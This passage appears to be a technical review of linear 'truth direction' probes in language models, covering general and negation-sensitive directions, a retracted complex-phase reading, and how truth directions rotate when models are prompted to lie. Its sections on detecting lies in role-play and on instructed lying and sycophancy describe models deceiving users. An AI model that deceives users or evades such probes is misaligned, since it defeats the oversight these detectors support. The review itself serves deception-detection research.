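1. Fit t_G on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Use logistic regression to find a polarity direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, whether they are true or false.
3. Project each activation onto both directions, and multiply the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
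4. Fit a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers.

Step 2 allows for the slightly different cut-offs that affirmative and negated statements need along t_G. Its polarity direction is not t_P, which TTPD doesn't use. Step 3 corrects for length, since projections onto t_G tend to shrink as statements get longer. Bürger and colleagues estimated this effect from noisy data on one topic, and they expect the correction to need more work for long texts.

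Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad restate the method in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), but their formula for the truth direction is different:

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are activations with the average subtracted, and y contains the labels. This formula predicts labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict activations from labels. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ tilts the direction, much as Σ⁻¹ does in mass-mean probing. Results for one regression may therefore not hold for the other.

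Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with logistic regression and contrast-consistent search (CCS), training all three on both polarities:

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 82.3 ± 5.6% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1 ± 0.4% | 70.2 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 3.6% |
| Role-play replies | 95 ± 2% | 79 ± 8% | 73 ± 12% |

Ordinary logistic regression does as well as TTPD on unseen topics. So a classifier can use a single direction, without a separate axis for negation, if its training data contain enough negated statements. The second axis explains why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail.

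TTPD's largest advantage is in the role-play test. Bürger and colleagues used 26 scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house, and wrote each one both with and without an incentive to lie. LLaMA3-8B produced 208 replies, which Bürger sorted by hand into 49 clear lies, 55 clearly honest replies and 104 others. TTPD recognised 90% of the clear lies, and logistic regression recognised 57%. On 18 less clear-cut lies, both methods scored 68%.

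The model usually lied in scenarios that gave it an incentive to lie, so a detector could do well here by detecting the incentive instead of the lie. Only six replies from those scenarios were honest. TTPD classified these correctly 90% of the time on average, but six replies are too few to rule this out.

The headline figure for role-play also varies between versions of the paper by Bürger and colleagues. It is 95% in the first version, 82% in the abstract on the conference website, and 94% in the final abstract. In later work, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer formats.

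### The angle between affirmative and negated truth

Whether an affirmative probe fails on negated statements depends on the relative lengths of t_G and t_P. Multiplying out t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P gives

t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the affirmative and negated directions are less than 90 degrees apart, and a probe along t_A ranks negated statements mostly correctly. If the lengths are equal, the two directions are perpendicular and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks them backwards.

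Vicidomini measured this angle in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing a true and a false version of each fact, each in affirmative and negated form. At layer 14, the cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, an angle of about 114.5 degrees.

To see what this implies, suppose that t_A and t_N both have length 1. Their sum and difference are then perpendicular, because

(t_A + t_N) · (t_A − t_N) = |t_A|² − |t_N|² = 0

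So t_G and t_P are perpendicular too. t_G lies halfway between t_A and t_N, about 57.3 degrees from each. Its length is cos 57.3° = 0.54, and t_P is about 1.56 times as long, at sin 57.3° = 0.84.

With t_G as the horizontal axis and t_P as the vertical one, true affirmative statements are centred on (0.54, 0.84) and true negated ones on (0.54, −0.84). The false statements are centred on the opposite points, (−0.54, −0.84) and (−0.54, 0.84). A probe along t_A gives the average true negated statement a score of

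0.54 × 0.54 − 0.84 × 0.84 = −0.41

and the average false one +0.41, so the order is inverted. A probe along t_G scores both kinds of true statement at +0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29 and both kinds of false statement at −0.29.

Vicidomini's results on facts left out of the fitting match this picture:

| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| t_A | negated statements | 0.079 |
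| t_G | negated statements | 0.954 |

The value of 0.079 is a real inversion, because the affirmative statements had already fixed which end of t_A means "true".

Vicidomini then applied the unlabelled method based on singular value decomposition to a mixture of affirmative and negated minimal pairs. At layer 15, the first axis had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G, so the method found the polarity-sensitive direction without any information about which pairs were negated. Vicidomini found a real second dimension only when the data included both polarities.

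The algebra shows why the method found t_P. On average, an affirmative pair has the difference d_A = 2(t_G + t_P), and a negated pair has d_N = 2(t_G − t_P). Ignoring variation around these averages, one pair of each kind contributes

d_A d_Aᵀ + d_N d_Nᵀ = 8(t_G t_Gᵀ + t_P t_Pᵀ)

The terms that mix t_G and t_P cancel. If the two directions are perpendicular, the first axis lies along the longer one. In this model that is t_P, but in a layer where t_G is longer the same method would return t_G. This limits the method's use for finding truth without labels, because on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements, an axis along t_P would rank half of them correctly and half backwards, for an overall AUROC of about 0.5.

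### A stable code or a stage of processing?

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model, choosing the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For LLaMA3-8B this was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that the choice of layer produced the two-dimensional result. They repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model.

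Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, and at layer 25 the probes worked well on both.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling. They conclude that the plane reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

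These numbers fit the formula for t_A · t_N. When t_P is the larger part, affirmative probes should invert on negated statements, as they do up to layer 10. When the two parts are equal, the probes should be near chance on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues saw this at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false negated statements didn't separate along t_A.

There is also a good reason to expect this order. Let c be 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. The truth of the sentence is then c × p. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true because c and p are both −1. If a layer represents c and p only as separate directions, no linear probe can separate true from false sentences across both polarities, for the same reason that none could separate true from false pairs before normalisation in the one-layer model of Ravfogel and colleagues. The model first has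 to combine c and p in a nonlinear step.

On this account, t_P is an intermediate result. The model first matches Paris with France and later accounts for the "not". Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, but polarity can't be the whole explanation. A probe that only detected "not" would score all negated statements similarly, giving an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires information about whether the city and country match.

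Other models don't all make the transition at the same depth. In Vicidomini's 1.5-billion-parameter model, t_P was still the longer direction halfway through the 28 layers. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negations in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B, at a depth where the probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work well. Their experiment differed in several ways, including its use of nonlinear probes and of activations at the last word instead of the full stop. The model itself may also matter. Bao and colleagues find that more capable models have more consistent truth directions, particularly under negation, so a weaker model might complete the transition late or not at all.

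The evidence therefore favours the view that the two dimensions reflect a stage of processing rather than a stable code, at least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poulis and colleagues report the variance fractions only for that model and for statements about cities. Their result doesn't count against t_G, which becomes more important in the middle layers. It does mean that a researcher needs negated statements in the training data far more when reading an early layer than a later one.

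### Is the general direction really general?

In an online forum discussion of the paper by Bürger and colleagues, Kretschmar asked whether t_G is a basic feature that the model uses or a mixture of several features. Kretschmar described t_P as XOR(is_true, is_negated), which holds when exactly one of the two conditions does. t_G might also contain a feature such as XOR(is_true, is_french), which is identical to truth in English sentences, where is_french is always false, but reversed in French ones.

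Suppose that t_G = g + f, where g represents truth in every language and f is the part that reverses in French. If g and f are perpendicular, true and false French statements differ along t_G in proportion to

|g|² − |f|²

This has the same form as the equation for negation. If f is longer than g, a direction that works perfectly in English will rank French statements backwards. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has the same problem with negated ones, and t_G could have it with any property that never varied in its training data.

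The best evidence against a large hidden part of this kind is that t_G works on material unlike its training data. Bürger and colleagues fitted t_G to simple statements on six topics, all ending in a full stop. TTPD then correctly classified 98% of "larger than" and 97% of "smaller than" comparisons, and it also worked on the role-play replies. Any feature in t_G that reversed under one of these changes must have been smaller than the part that stayed the same.

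This limits the size of such features without ruling them out. The 75% accuracy on "and" and "or" statements is compatible with larger ones, although a badly placed cut-off could also explain some of the errors. Ying and colleagues point out that narrower truth directions may exist alongside the general one even when a probe transfers well. Training on equal numbers of English and French statements would remove f from the fitted direction, just as balancing affirmative and negated statements removes t_P, but researchers can only balance the properties they have thought of.

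## The view that truth is a phase in a complex plane

The phase interpretation treats truth as an angle in a complex plane. True statements point in one direction from the origin, and false statements are rotated away from that direction. Vicidomini has since withdrawn this interpretation, but there were sensible reasons to try it, and one of the scores that should have ruled it out came out in its favour.

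### Why an angle was a reasonable guess

The first reason is that language models rescale activations before they process them. In Gemma-2, for example, the rescaling step turns a vector x into

n(x) = (x / rms(x)) ⊙ (1 + γ)

Here rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry of x, γ is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Since rms(10x) is ten times rms(x), the vectors x and 10x give the same result. Each block therefore receives an activation's direction but not its length, so a readout that ignores length would use roughly the same information as the block.

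This argument has two weaknesses. First, the residual stream keeps its length between blocks, and that length affects how far the next addition turns it. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns the vector by 45 degrees, while adding it to (10, 0) turns it by less than 6. Second, the rescaling removes the length of the whole activation, whereas an angle in a plane ignores only the length of the activation's projection onto that plane. Two activations of equal length can have projections of very different lengths.

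A second reason is that some features in language models are circular. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another. A circle suits the days because Monday follows Sunday. It is harder to see why truth would need a circle, since nothing beyond "false" leads back to "true".

Directions can also carry meaning without lying on a circle. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions such as "The ball is left of the plane." They trained a linear map so that the distance between two objects indicates whether a relation links them, and the direction from one to the other indicates which relation it is. In Llama3-8B, the predicted distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the true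 ones in layers 12 to 15. The correlation for the type of relation was between 0.50 and 0.70. Both were near zero in a copy of the network with random weights. The result supports a geometric code for relations, but the directions run between pairs of objects in a real space of up to 512 dimensions, not in a complex plane.

The third reason comes from networks that compute with complex numbers throughout. Hioki (2026), in *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers*, trained such networks on small diagnostic tasks. An attention block decides which earlier tokens to use by comparing a query vector q with a key vector k, and the usual comparison is

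score = |q| |k| cos ∠(q, k)

Hioki divided out the two lengths, leaving the cosine at a fixed scale. With this change, the networks could retrieve one token from a sequence of 2,048 with an accuracy of 1.000; without it, they stayed at chance. Without the division, the scores are so nearly identical at the start of training that the network gets almost no signal about which token to prefer, though it could in principle represent the same solution. The experiment therefore shows that ignoring length helps complex networks learn, but not where they store meaning.

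Another of Hioki's experiments isolates the effect of phase. A complex-valued network reached about 92.7% accuracy on Path-X, a task with sequences of 16,384 steps. At every step, part of the network multiplies a stored state by complex numbers, which rotates and shrinks it. When Hioki removed the rotation by setting the phase of those numbers to zero, the network's accuracy never rose above chance.

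Language models can also be built on complex numbers. The one in *Phase-Associative Memory* (Vishwakarma and Agostino, 2026), which has about 100 million parameters, does not yet predict text as well as a matched transformer. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 30.0 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, compared with 27.1 for the transformer.

In all these complex networks, phase is part of the arithmetic. A complex weight a + ib sends the point (x, y) to

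(ax − by, bx + ay)

which rotates the point about the origin and changes its length. Kumar (2026), in *When do complex-valued neural networks help?*, describes this as an ordinary real layer under a constraint. A layer that mixes two real channels freely has four numbers to choose, and complex multiplication allows it only two, a and b. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model in which Vicidomini looked for a phase, has real activations and no such constraint. Calling two of its directions "real" and "imaginary" supplies the notation of complex numbers but not their multiplication. The complex networks therefore show that phase can do useful work where the architecture provides for it. Whether a plane chosen after training in an ordinary model has a meaningful phase is something one has to measure.

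### From two directions to one complex number

Vicidomini's plane starts from the singular value decomposition of minimal-pair differences. Its first direction, v₁, is the truth axis, and v₂ is the next direction, perpendicular to v₁. Projecting an activation onto both and calibrating the results on the training pairs gives

z = Re + i·Im

so an activation of 1,536 numbers becomes a single complex number, with length |z| and angle θ.

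Vicidomini compared four ways of scoring z:

- The real-axis score is Re, and ignores Im.
- The phase score measures how far θ deviates from the positive real axis, so a state at 18 degrees looks truer than one at 60, whichever side of the axis they are on.
- The magnitude score brings the length |z| back in as a weight on the angular reading.
- The two-dimensional score is a logistic regression on Re and Im, which can tilt or shift the boundary between true and false but has to keep it straight.

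The second direction is a poor candidate for an imaginary axis, for a reason that has nothing to do with language models. If dᵢ is again the difference within pair i, the directions from a singular value decomposition always satisfy

(d₁·v₁)(d₁·v₂) + … + (dₙ·v₁)(dₙ·v₂) = 0

Suppose the two sentences of every pair are equally far apart along v₁, with the true one always on the same side. Then dᵢ·v₁ is the same number for every pair, and dividing it out shows that the differences along v₂ add up to zero. True and false statements therefore have the same average on the imaginary axis. Real pairs are less uniform, so the cancellation is only partial, but the method still tends to shift any average difference between true and false out of v₂ and into v₁. If this plane adds nothing, that is weak evidence about other planes, such as one whose second axis a researcher has trained to separate true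 from false.

### Why phase and sign give the same verdicts

The phase score can't disagree with the real axis about any individual statement, so long as both use their natural cut-offs. The cosine of the angle is

cos θ = Re / |z|

and |z| is never negative, so cos θ has the same sign as Re. The cosine is positive exactly when θ lies less than 90 degrees from the positive real axis. A rule that calls a statement true when its deviation is under 90 degrees is therefore the same rule as one that calls it true when Re is above zero. (A narrower cut-off, such as 60 degrees, would accept a wedge of the plane instead of half of it, and could give different verdicts.)

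AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not on a cut-off, and the real axis and the phase can order statements differently. For example, a state at 2 + 2i has a larger real part than one at 1 + 0.1i, but its phase is 45 degrees, while the other's is about 6. The real axis therefore ranks the first statement as truer and the phase score ranks the second as truer, although both methods classify both statements as true.

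To see what the phase score does to the order, divide the top and bottom of Re / |z| by the size of Im. With t = Re / |Im|, this gives

cos θ = t / √(1 + t²)

which rises whenever t rises. Ranking by phase is thus the same as ranking by Re / |Im|. If the imaginary part is noise, the phase score takes a useful number and divides it by a random one.

The damage is limited because the two scores can order a true–false pair differently only when both statements' real parts have the same sign. Suppose that 72% of true statements have a positive real part and 72% of false statements have a negative one. In 52% of true–false pairs (0.72 × 0.72), both statements have the correct sign, and both scores order them correctly. In another 8%, both have the wrong sign, and both scores order them incorrectly. The scores can disagree only on the remaining 40%.

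### The scores

Vicidomini worked at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fitting everything on some of the pairs and testing on the rest. The mixed set combines CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

| Dataset | Pairs | Real axis | Phase | Magnitude | Two-dimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.936 | 0.931 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.795 |
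| Mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

On the first two datasets, the phase score is slightly worse than the real-axis score, and the two-dimensional score is about the same. The scores in the magnitude column stay within 0.002 of the real-axis scores on every dataset because the simplest way to weight the angle reading by length, |z| × cos θ, equals the real part, Re(z).

If the imaginary axis has nothing to do with truth, the phase score should be slightly lower than the score along the real axis. Assuming the scores along both axes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.938 along the real axis implies about 0.92 for phase, and 0.792 implies about 0.77. The observed values are 0.928 and 0.771. Noise along the imaginary axis is therefore enough to explain the results for these two datasets, without any role for phase.

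Vicidomini also tested the phase score on artificial data in which false states differed from true ones only by a change of sign along the real axis, with no rotation. The score still separated the two classes, because a state with a negative real part and almost no imaginary part has an angle of about 180 degrees by definition. The apparent rotation of falsehoods away from the truth was a sign change expressed in polar coordinates. Because of this result and the scores above, Vicidomini called the complex framing "decorative" and retracted it.

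The check on artificial data supports the retraction by showing that a phase score can succeed where no rotation exists, so its success isn't evidence of one. The check can't show that real activations have no rotation. Testing that requires comparing the phase with the real axis, and on the mixed set this comparison also supports the retraction.

### Why does phase win on the mixed set?

Vicidomini concludes that no polar reformulation adds more than 0.02 to the AUROC, but on the mixed set the phase score beats the real axis by 0.038. If the second coordinate were noise, the phase score's AUROC should have dropped to about 0.62 on that set, roughly 0.05 below its actual value.

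The gain may be real, but it could also be due to chance. Each AUROC has a sampling error of about 0.022, so two independent scores would differ by about 0.031 through sampling alone. The error of the difference is probably smaller here, because the two scores rank the same statements using much of the same information. Vicidomini doesn't estimate that error for this comparison, and the test with shuffled labels covers only the real axis.

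The two-dimensional score can use information about truth along the imaginary axis, but it improves on the real axis alone by only 0.013. If the phase score's gain is real, it therefore comes mostly from something that a straight boundary can't use.

That leaves the division by length, which could help when a dataset combines two kinds of material. Here is an invented case:

1. Half of the statements have real parts of +1 or −1, and 90% of them fall on the correct side.
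2. The other half have real parts of +5 or −5, and only 60% fall on the correct side.
3. The imaginary parts grow in the same proportion, so the deviation from the real axis depends only on the side.

The real axis gives an AUROC of 0.675, because a false statement misplaced at +5 ranks above every correctly placed true one at +1. The phase score puts both kinds on the same scale and gives 0.75. This improvement is twice the margin in Vicidomini's table, even though the example involves no rotation.

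Several details fit this explanation. Vicidomini warns that mixing the two datasets introduces a spurious direction that reflects sentence format, and the second fitted axis could easily pick up that direction. The size of the imaginary part would then partly indicate which dataset a statement came from. In a separate descriptive analysis that fitted axes to each dataset on its own, the real-axis AUROCs were 0.795 for CounterFact and 0.656 for TruthfulQA. The AUROC for the mixture, 0.638, is lower than both. This would be expected if the two datasets' scores were on different scales, but a single axis that fits both datasets poorly would have the same effect.

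This explanation is still a guess, but two easy experiments could test it. The first would rescale each dataset's scores separately before pooling them, which should remove the advantage of phase if the explanation is right. The second would replace v₂ with a random direction perpendicular to v₁. If the phase score still does better than the real axis, the imaginary axis has no special role, and the benefit comes from dividing by a quantity that varies with the size of the activation.

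### How one angle can score both 0.771 and 0.504

Vicidomini reports two results for the angle that look incompatible. On CounterFact, the phase score separates the classes fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.771. In a later analysis of the same kind of data, "the argument θ" reaches only 0.504, about chance level, and Vicidomini concludes that phase is empty.

The two figures are based on different measures of the angle. Vicidomini describes the phase score as an "angular-deviation" score, meaning the angle's distance from the positive real axis, from 0 to 180 degrees. The argument is the signed angle, from −180 to +180 degrees. To illustrate the effect of this difference, suppose four true statements lie at (2, ±0.5) and (1, ±0.5), and four false ones at (−2, ±0.5) and (−1, ±0.5).

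| Points | Label | Signed argument | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) | true | 14° and −14° | 14° |
| (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | true | 27° and −27° | 27° |
| (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) | false | 153° and −153° | 153° |
| (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) | false | 166° and −166° | 166° |

The deviation separates the classes perfectly, since every true statement is within 27 degrees of the axis and every false one is at least 153 degrees away. Ranking the same points by signed argument puts two of the false statements above all the true ones and the other two below. Each true statement therefore ranks above half of the false ones, so the AUROC is 8/16, or 0.5.

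The same result holds whenever each class is symmetric about the real axis, meaning that every point has a mirror image in the same class. Reflecting the plane across this axis changes θ to −θ, which leaves both classes unchanged but reverses the order of every true–false pair. Only an AUROC of 0.5 stays the same when every pair is reversed, so the signed argument performs at chance however strong the signal is along the real axis.

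Ranking angles is flawed because it treats a circle as a line. Angles of +179 and −179 degrees are 2 degrees apart on the circle, but a ranking puts them at opposite ends. Kumar avoids this jump by representing each angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which changes smoothly around the whole circle.

The value of 0.504 on CounterFact is what a good truth axis with a symmetric second coordinate would produce, so it is not evidence that the angle is uninformative. Vicidomini also reports values for the argument of 0.584 on TruthfulQA and 0.556 on the mixture, and attributes the small excess over 0.5 to the sign of the real part. That cannot fully explain it, because the sign alone gives 0.5 whenever the second coordinate is symmetric. The imaginary parts must be off-centre or related to truth in some way. A researcher could rule out the less interesting possibility, an off-centre axis, by centring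 Im on held-out statements before taking the angle.

The same analysis also scored the length |z| alone, a comparison that does not have this flaw. The AUROCs were 0.560 on CounterFact, 0.558 on TruthfulQA and 0.543 on the mixture, so true and false states lie at similar distances from the origin.

### An arrangement that would need an angle

An angular readout works for some patterns of points that no straight boundary can separate. The clearest candidate uses negation. The example that follows is an illustration, and nobody in this literature has reported a model in which truth takes only this form.

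The horizontal axis of the plane is t_P, the direction on which true and false swap sides between affirmative and negated sentences. The vertical axis is polarity, which is positive for affirmative sentences and negative for those with "not".

| Statement | t_P | Polarity | Angle θ | sin 2θ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 45° | 1 | true |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | 135° | −1 | false |
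| Paris is not in Japan. | −1 | −1 | −135° | 1 | true |
| Paris is not in France. | 1 | −1 | −45° | −1 | false |

The true statements occupy opposite corners of a square, and so do the false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. But truth is the sign of the product of the two coordinates. With x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ,

xy = r² cos θ sin θ = (r²/2) sin 2θ

so the sign of sin 2θ classifies all four statements correctly.

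Vicidomini's phase score would fail here too. The true statements deviate from the positive real axis by 45 and 135 degrees, and the false ones by 135 and 45, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Doubling the angle works because it makes opposite corners coincide. But the angle isn't necessary, since a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates works just as well.

An early layer could look something like this, before the model has accounted for the "not". Once the general direction t_G has developed, a single line is enough. Vicidomini's test of phase couldn't have detected the pattern because it used only affirmative sentences.

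### What a fair comparison would need

Kumar faced a similar problem with complex-valued networks, which sometimes outperform real ones for reasons unrelated to phase. The remedy was to give real-valued networks the same data in several forms and see which form was enough:

| View | Numbers supplied | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x, y | nothing |
| Polar | r, cos θ, sin θ | nothing |
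| Phase only | cos θ, sin θ | length |
| Magnitude only | r | angle |

Kumar added real networks with as many parameters as the complex one, and others that needed as much computation. The best representation depended on the task. For radio signals that encode data in their phase, phase-aware and complex models did best, while magnitude did best for a scheme that also varies amplitude. In a small study of quantum wavefunctions, networks that received only the magnitude classified momentum no better than chance, and networks with phase information solved the task. A problem of that kind can provide evidence for a phase, because removing the angle destroys the signal and no real coordinate carries it instead.

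In these comparisons, how researchers tune the networks matters as much as which networks they include. On one set of radio signals, Kumar's complex-valued network beat the best real-valued one by 22.94 percentage points when both used the same training settings. When each kind of network used its own best settings, the gap fell to 2.46 points. Most of the apparent advantage came from a high learning rate that disabled the real-valued networks at the first step of training but happened not to disable the complex-valued one.

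Vicidomini's comparison covers part of this design by including a version of each view, but it doesn't use the same classifier for all of them. The phase score divides one coordinate by a length, which is nonlinear, while the two-dimensional score allows only a straight-line boundary. Training the same small nonlinear classifier on each view of z, with separate tuning for each, would remove that mismatch. A classifier given Re and Im could then learn to compute Re / |z| if that helped. If it matched the phase score's 0.676 on the mixed set, the gain would come from the nonlinear step rather than the complex plane.

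For truth, the list should also include the real part alone. The phase-only view contains cos θ, which has the same sign as the real part, so it will do well wherever a truth direction exists. To support the phase view, the angle would have to predict truth better than the real part does on held-out statements. The two sources would need to share a scale in the data, and there would have to be enough negated sentences for a pattern like the one in the square to appear.

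## The view that the truth direction rotates across layers and contexts

According to the rotation view, a model has a truth direction that changes between layers, instructions or conversations. The rotation is the angle between two fitted directions or two displacements of an activation, not a phase that encodes one statement's truth. If this view is right, a probe that works in one setting can fail or give reversed answers in another, even though a linear boundary separates true from false statements in both.

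### Honest and lying instructions

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. They asked it whether statements were true or false, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) telling it to be honest and once with one telling it to lie. For example, the model called "Antananarivo is a name of a country" false under the first prompt and true under the second. At every layer, they fit a truth direction for each prompt using the difference of means. They labeled statements by whether they were actually true, regardless of the model's answer.

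The two directions start out roughly parallel. From about layer 9 they move apart, and they become perpendicular before ending up more than 90 degrees apart. Yang and colleagues measure this with

r = max (cᵢ − cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the cosine between the two directions at a layer i in the first half of the model, and cⱼ is the cosine at a layer j in the second half. If the cosine never changes, r is 0, and if it falls from 1 to −1, r is 2. They computed the cosines in the full activation space, so the result doesn't depend on a two-dimensional picture.

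Yang and colleagues tried 156 different lying prompts, and r averaged 1.45 when the model did lie. Since the cosine starts near 1, this corresponds to a lowest cosine of about −0.45, an angle of 117 degrees. They describe the late directions as nearly opposite, which fits their strongest prompts better than the average one. The pattern was noisier in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which followed the lying instruction less reliably.

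### Other tasks

Yang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three other tasks. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model must identify which side the plant is on from Alice's or Bob's point of view. For this task, they fitted a left–right direction instead of a truth direction. In the sycophancy task, the system prompt instructs the model to agree with the user, who states a wrong opinion.

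Yang and colleagues intended the hallucination task as a negative control. It compares statements the model judges correctly at least eight times out of ten with statements it judges wrongly at least that often. The model gets no instruction to change its answer, so they expected no rotation. For each task, they also shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times and measured r each time.

| Task | Mean r | Shuffled runs with at least as much rotation |
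|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | under 0.01% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.40 | under 0.01% |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 63% |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.03% |

The spatial result is almost as large as the lying result, so whatever causes the pattern isn't specific to truth. The other two results fit the paper's summary less well. The paper reports rotation in sycophancy, but shuffled labels usually produced at least as much. The sycophancy prompts also pair every true statement with a user who calls it false, so the fitted direction includes the difference in the user's opinion.

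Hallucination has the smallest r, but its r is still well above what shuffled labels give. The better reason to treat hallucination separately is that true and false statements are less distinct when the model gets them wrong. Their activations also form curves in the later layers, which a single direction describes poorly.

### Turning, or shrinking through zero

A cosine can go from 1 to −1 in two ways. Let u be the honest direction, with length 1, and w the lying direction. If w turns through a second dimension, then

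w = u cos φ + v sin φ

where v is perpendicular to u and φ grows from 0 to 180 degrees. The length of w never changes. Halfway through, w equals v, and true and false statements are as far apart as before, but along a different line.

Alternatively, w may shrink to nothing and grow again on the other side:

w = a u, with a falling from 1 to −1

When a is 0, the average true and false activations coincide, and a probe based on the difference of means has nothing to find.

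A gradual change in the cosine doesn't rule out shrinking. Exact shrinking would make the cosine jump straight from 1 to −1, but if a small perpendicular part remains, so that w = a u + 0.1 v, the cosine is 0.98 at a = 0.5, 0.71 at a = 0.1 and 0 at a = 0. Averaging over many prompts that cross zero at different layers would also turn sudden jumps into a smooth curve.

The two cases differ in how well true and false statements separate at the crossing. Yang and colleagues report high separation in the early and middle layers under both instructions. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) read the same model's activations just before the answer, under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. For statements about cities, the true and false clusters began to split around layer 8. They were almost linearly separable by layer 14, and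 stayed distinct through layer 32 under all three prompts.

Probe accuracy under the deceptive prompt favours turning, because it peaks at about layer 14 instead of dipping there. The attention heads with the most influence on lying are in layers 13 to 15, so the crossing is probably nearby. But a probe with 4,096 inputs can be accurate even when the difference between the averages is short, as long as that difference is consistent. Comparing the lengths of w and u at each layer would be a stricter test. The evidence is also limited to simple facts. On two more varied collections of statements, Long and colleagues found that the true and false clusters overlapped under every prompt.

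### The answer the model is about to give

Even if w rotates, the model may not contain any direction that rotates. When the model is told to lie, its answer is nearly always the opposite of the truth. In Long and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. If a probe is fitted within only one of these conditions, we can't tell whether it detects the statement's truth or the model's coming answer, because each predicts the other.

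Suppose that the model has two fixed, perpendicular directions of length 1, t for the truth of the statement and a for the answer. Their strengths at a given layer are α and β. Under the honest prompt the answer agrees with the truth, and under the lying prompt it doesn't, so the fitted directions are

honest: αt + βa

lying: αt − βa

and the cosine between them is

(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

The table shows what happens if truth is strong in early layers and the answer is strong in late ones.

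| Depth | α | β | Cosine | Length of each fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| | 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 1.12 |
| Late | 0.2 | 1 | −0.92 | 1.02 |

Although t and a stay fixed, the fitted directions go from parallel to nearly opposite, and true and false statements stay well separated throughout. The algebra is the same as for the general and polarity-sensitive directions, with the instruction to lie replacing the word "not". The answer component would have to be about 1.6 times as strong as the truth component to produce the average late cosine of −0.45.

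The spatial result fits this explanation, since changing from Alice's viewpoint to Bob's also reverses the answer. An experiment by Yang and colleagues on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, also fits it. They ran the model with the honest prompt but replaced the output of selected heads with those heads' average output under lying prompts. Replacing a single head usually had little effect. Replacing up to 30 of the most influential heads together moved the model's answers towards the lie and rotated the truth direction, and the two effects grew together. Replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

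Yang and colleagues say only that rotation and lying seem to have a common cause, not that rotation causes lying. If the late direction mostly represents the answer, the two are linked more closely than by a common cause, because anything that reverses the answer also reverses the direction.

Long and colleagues instead favour the view that the factual signal stays intact and later layers change which word the model outputs. They argue that a single boundary at a middle layer predicts the answer under all three prompts. However, they trained a separate probe for each prompt, so their results don't show that the boundary is shared. They also didn't intervene on the model.

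The best evidence against the answer explanation is weak. It comes from six prompts that failed to make the model lie. The answer didn't reverse under these prompts, so r should have been close to 0 if that explanation were right, but it averaged 1.03. Six prompts is a small sample, and r is the largest drop between any two layers, so noisy directions inflate it.

The hallucination data could provide another test. The model answers wrongly for one group of statements and correctly for the other, so if the late direction represents the answer, the two groups' late directions should point opposite ways. The late cosines would show whether they do, but r can't, because a cosine that is negative at every layer doesn't have to drop.

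A cleaner experiment would have the model answer with one of two letters, and tell it which letter means "true" only after it has read the statement. If the honest and lying directions pointed opposite ways before the model was told, the difference couldn't come from preparing to output a particular word. The model might still be preparing to affirm or deny the statement, which is harder to distinguish from a change in how it represents truth.

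### Following one statement through the layers

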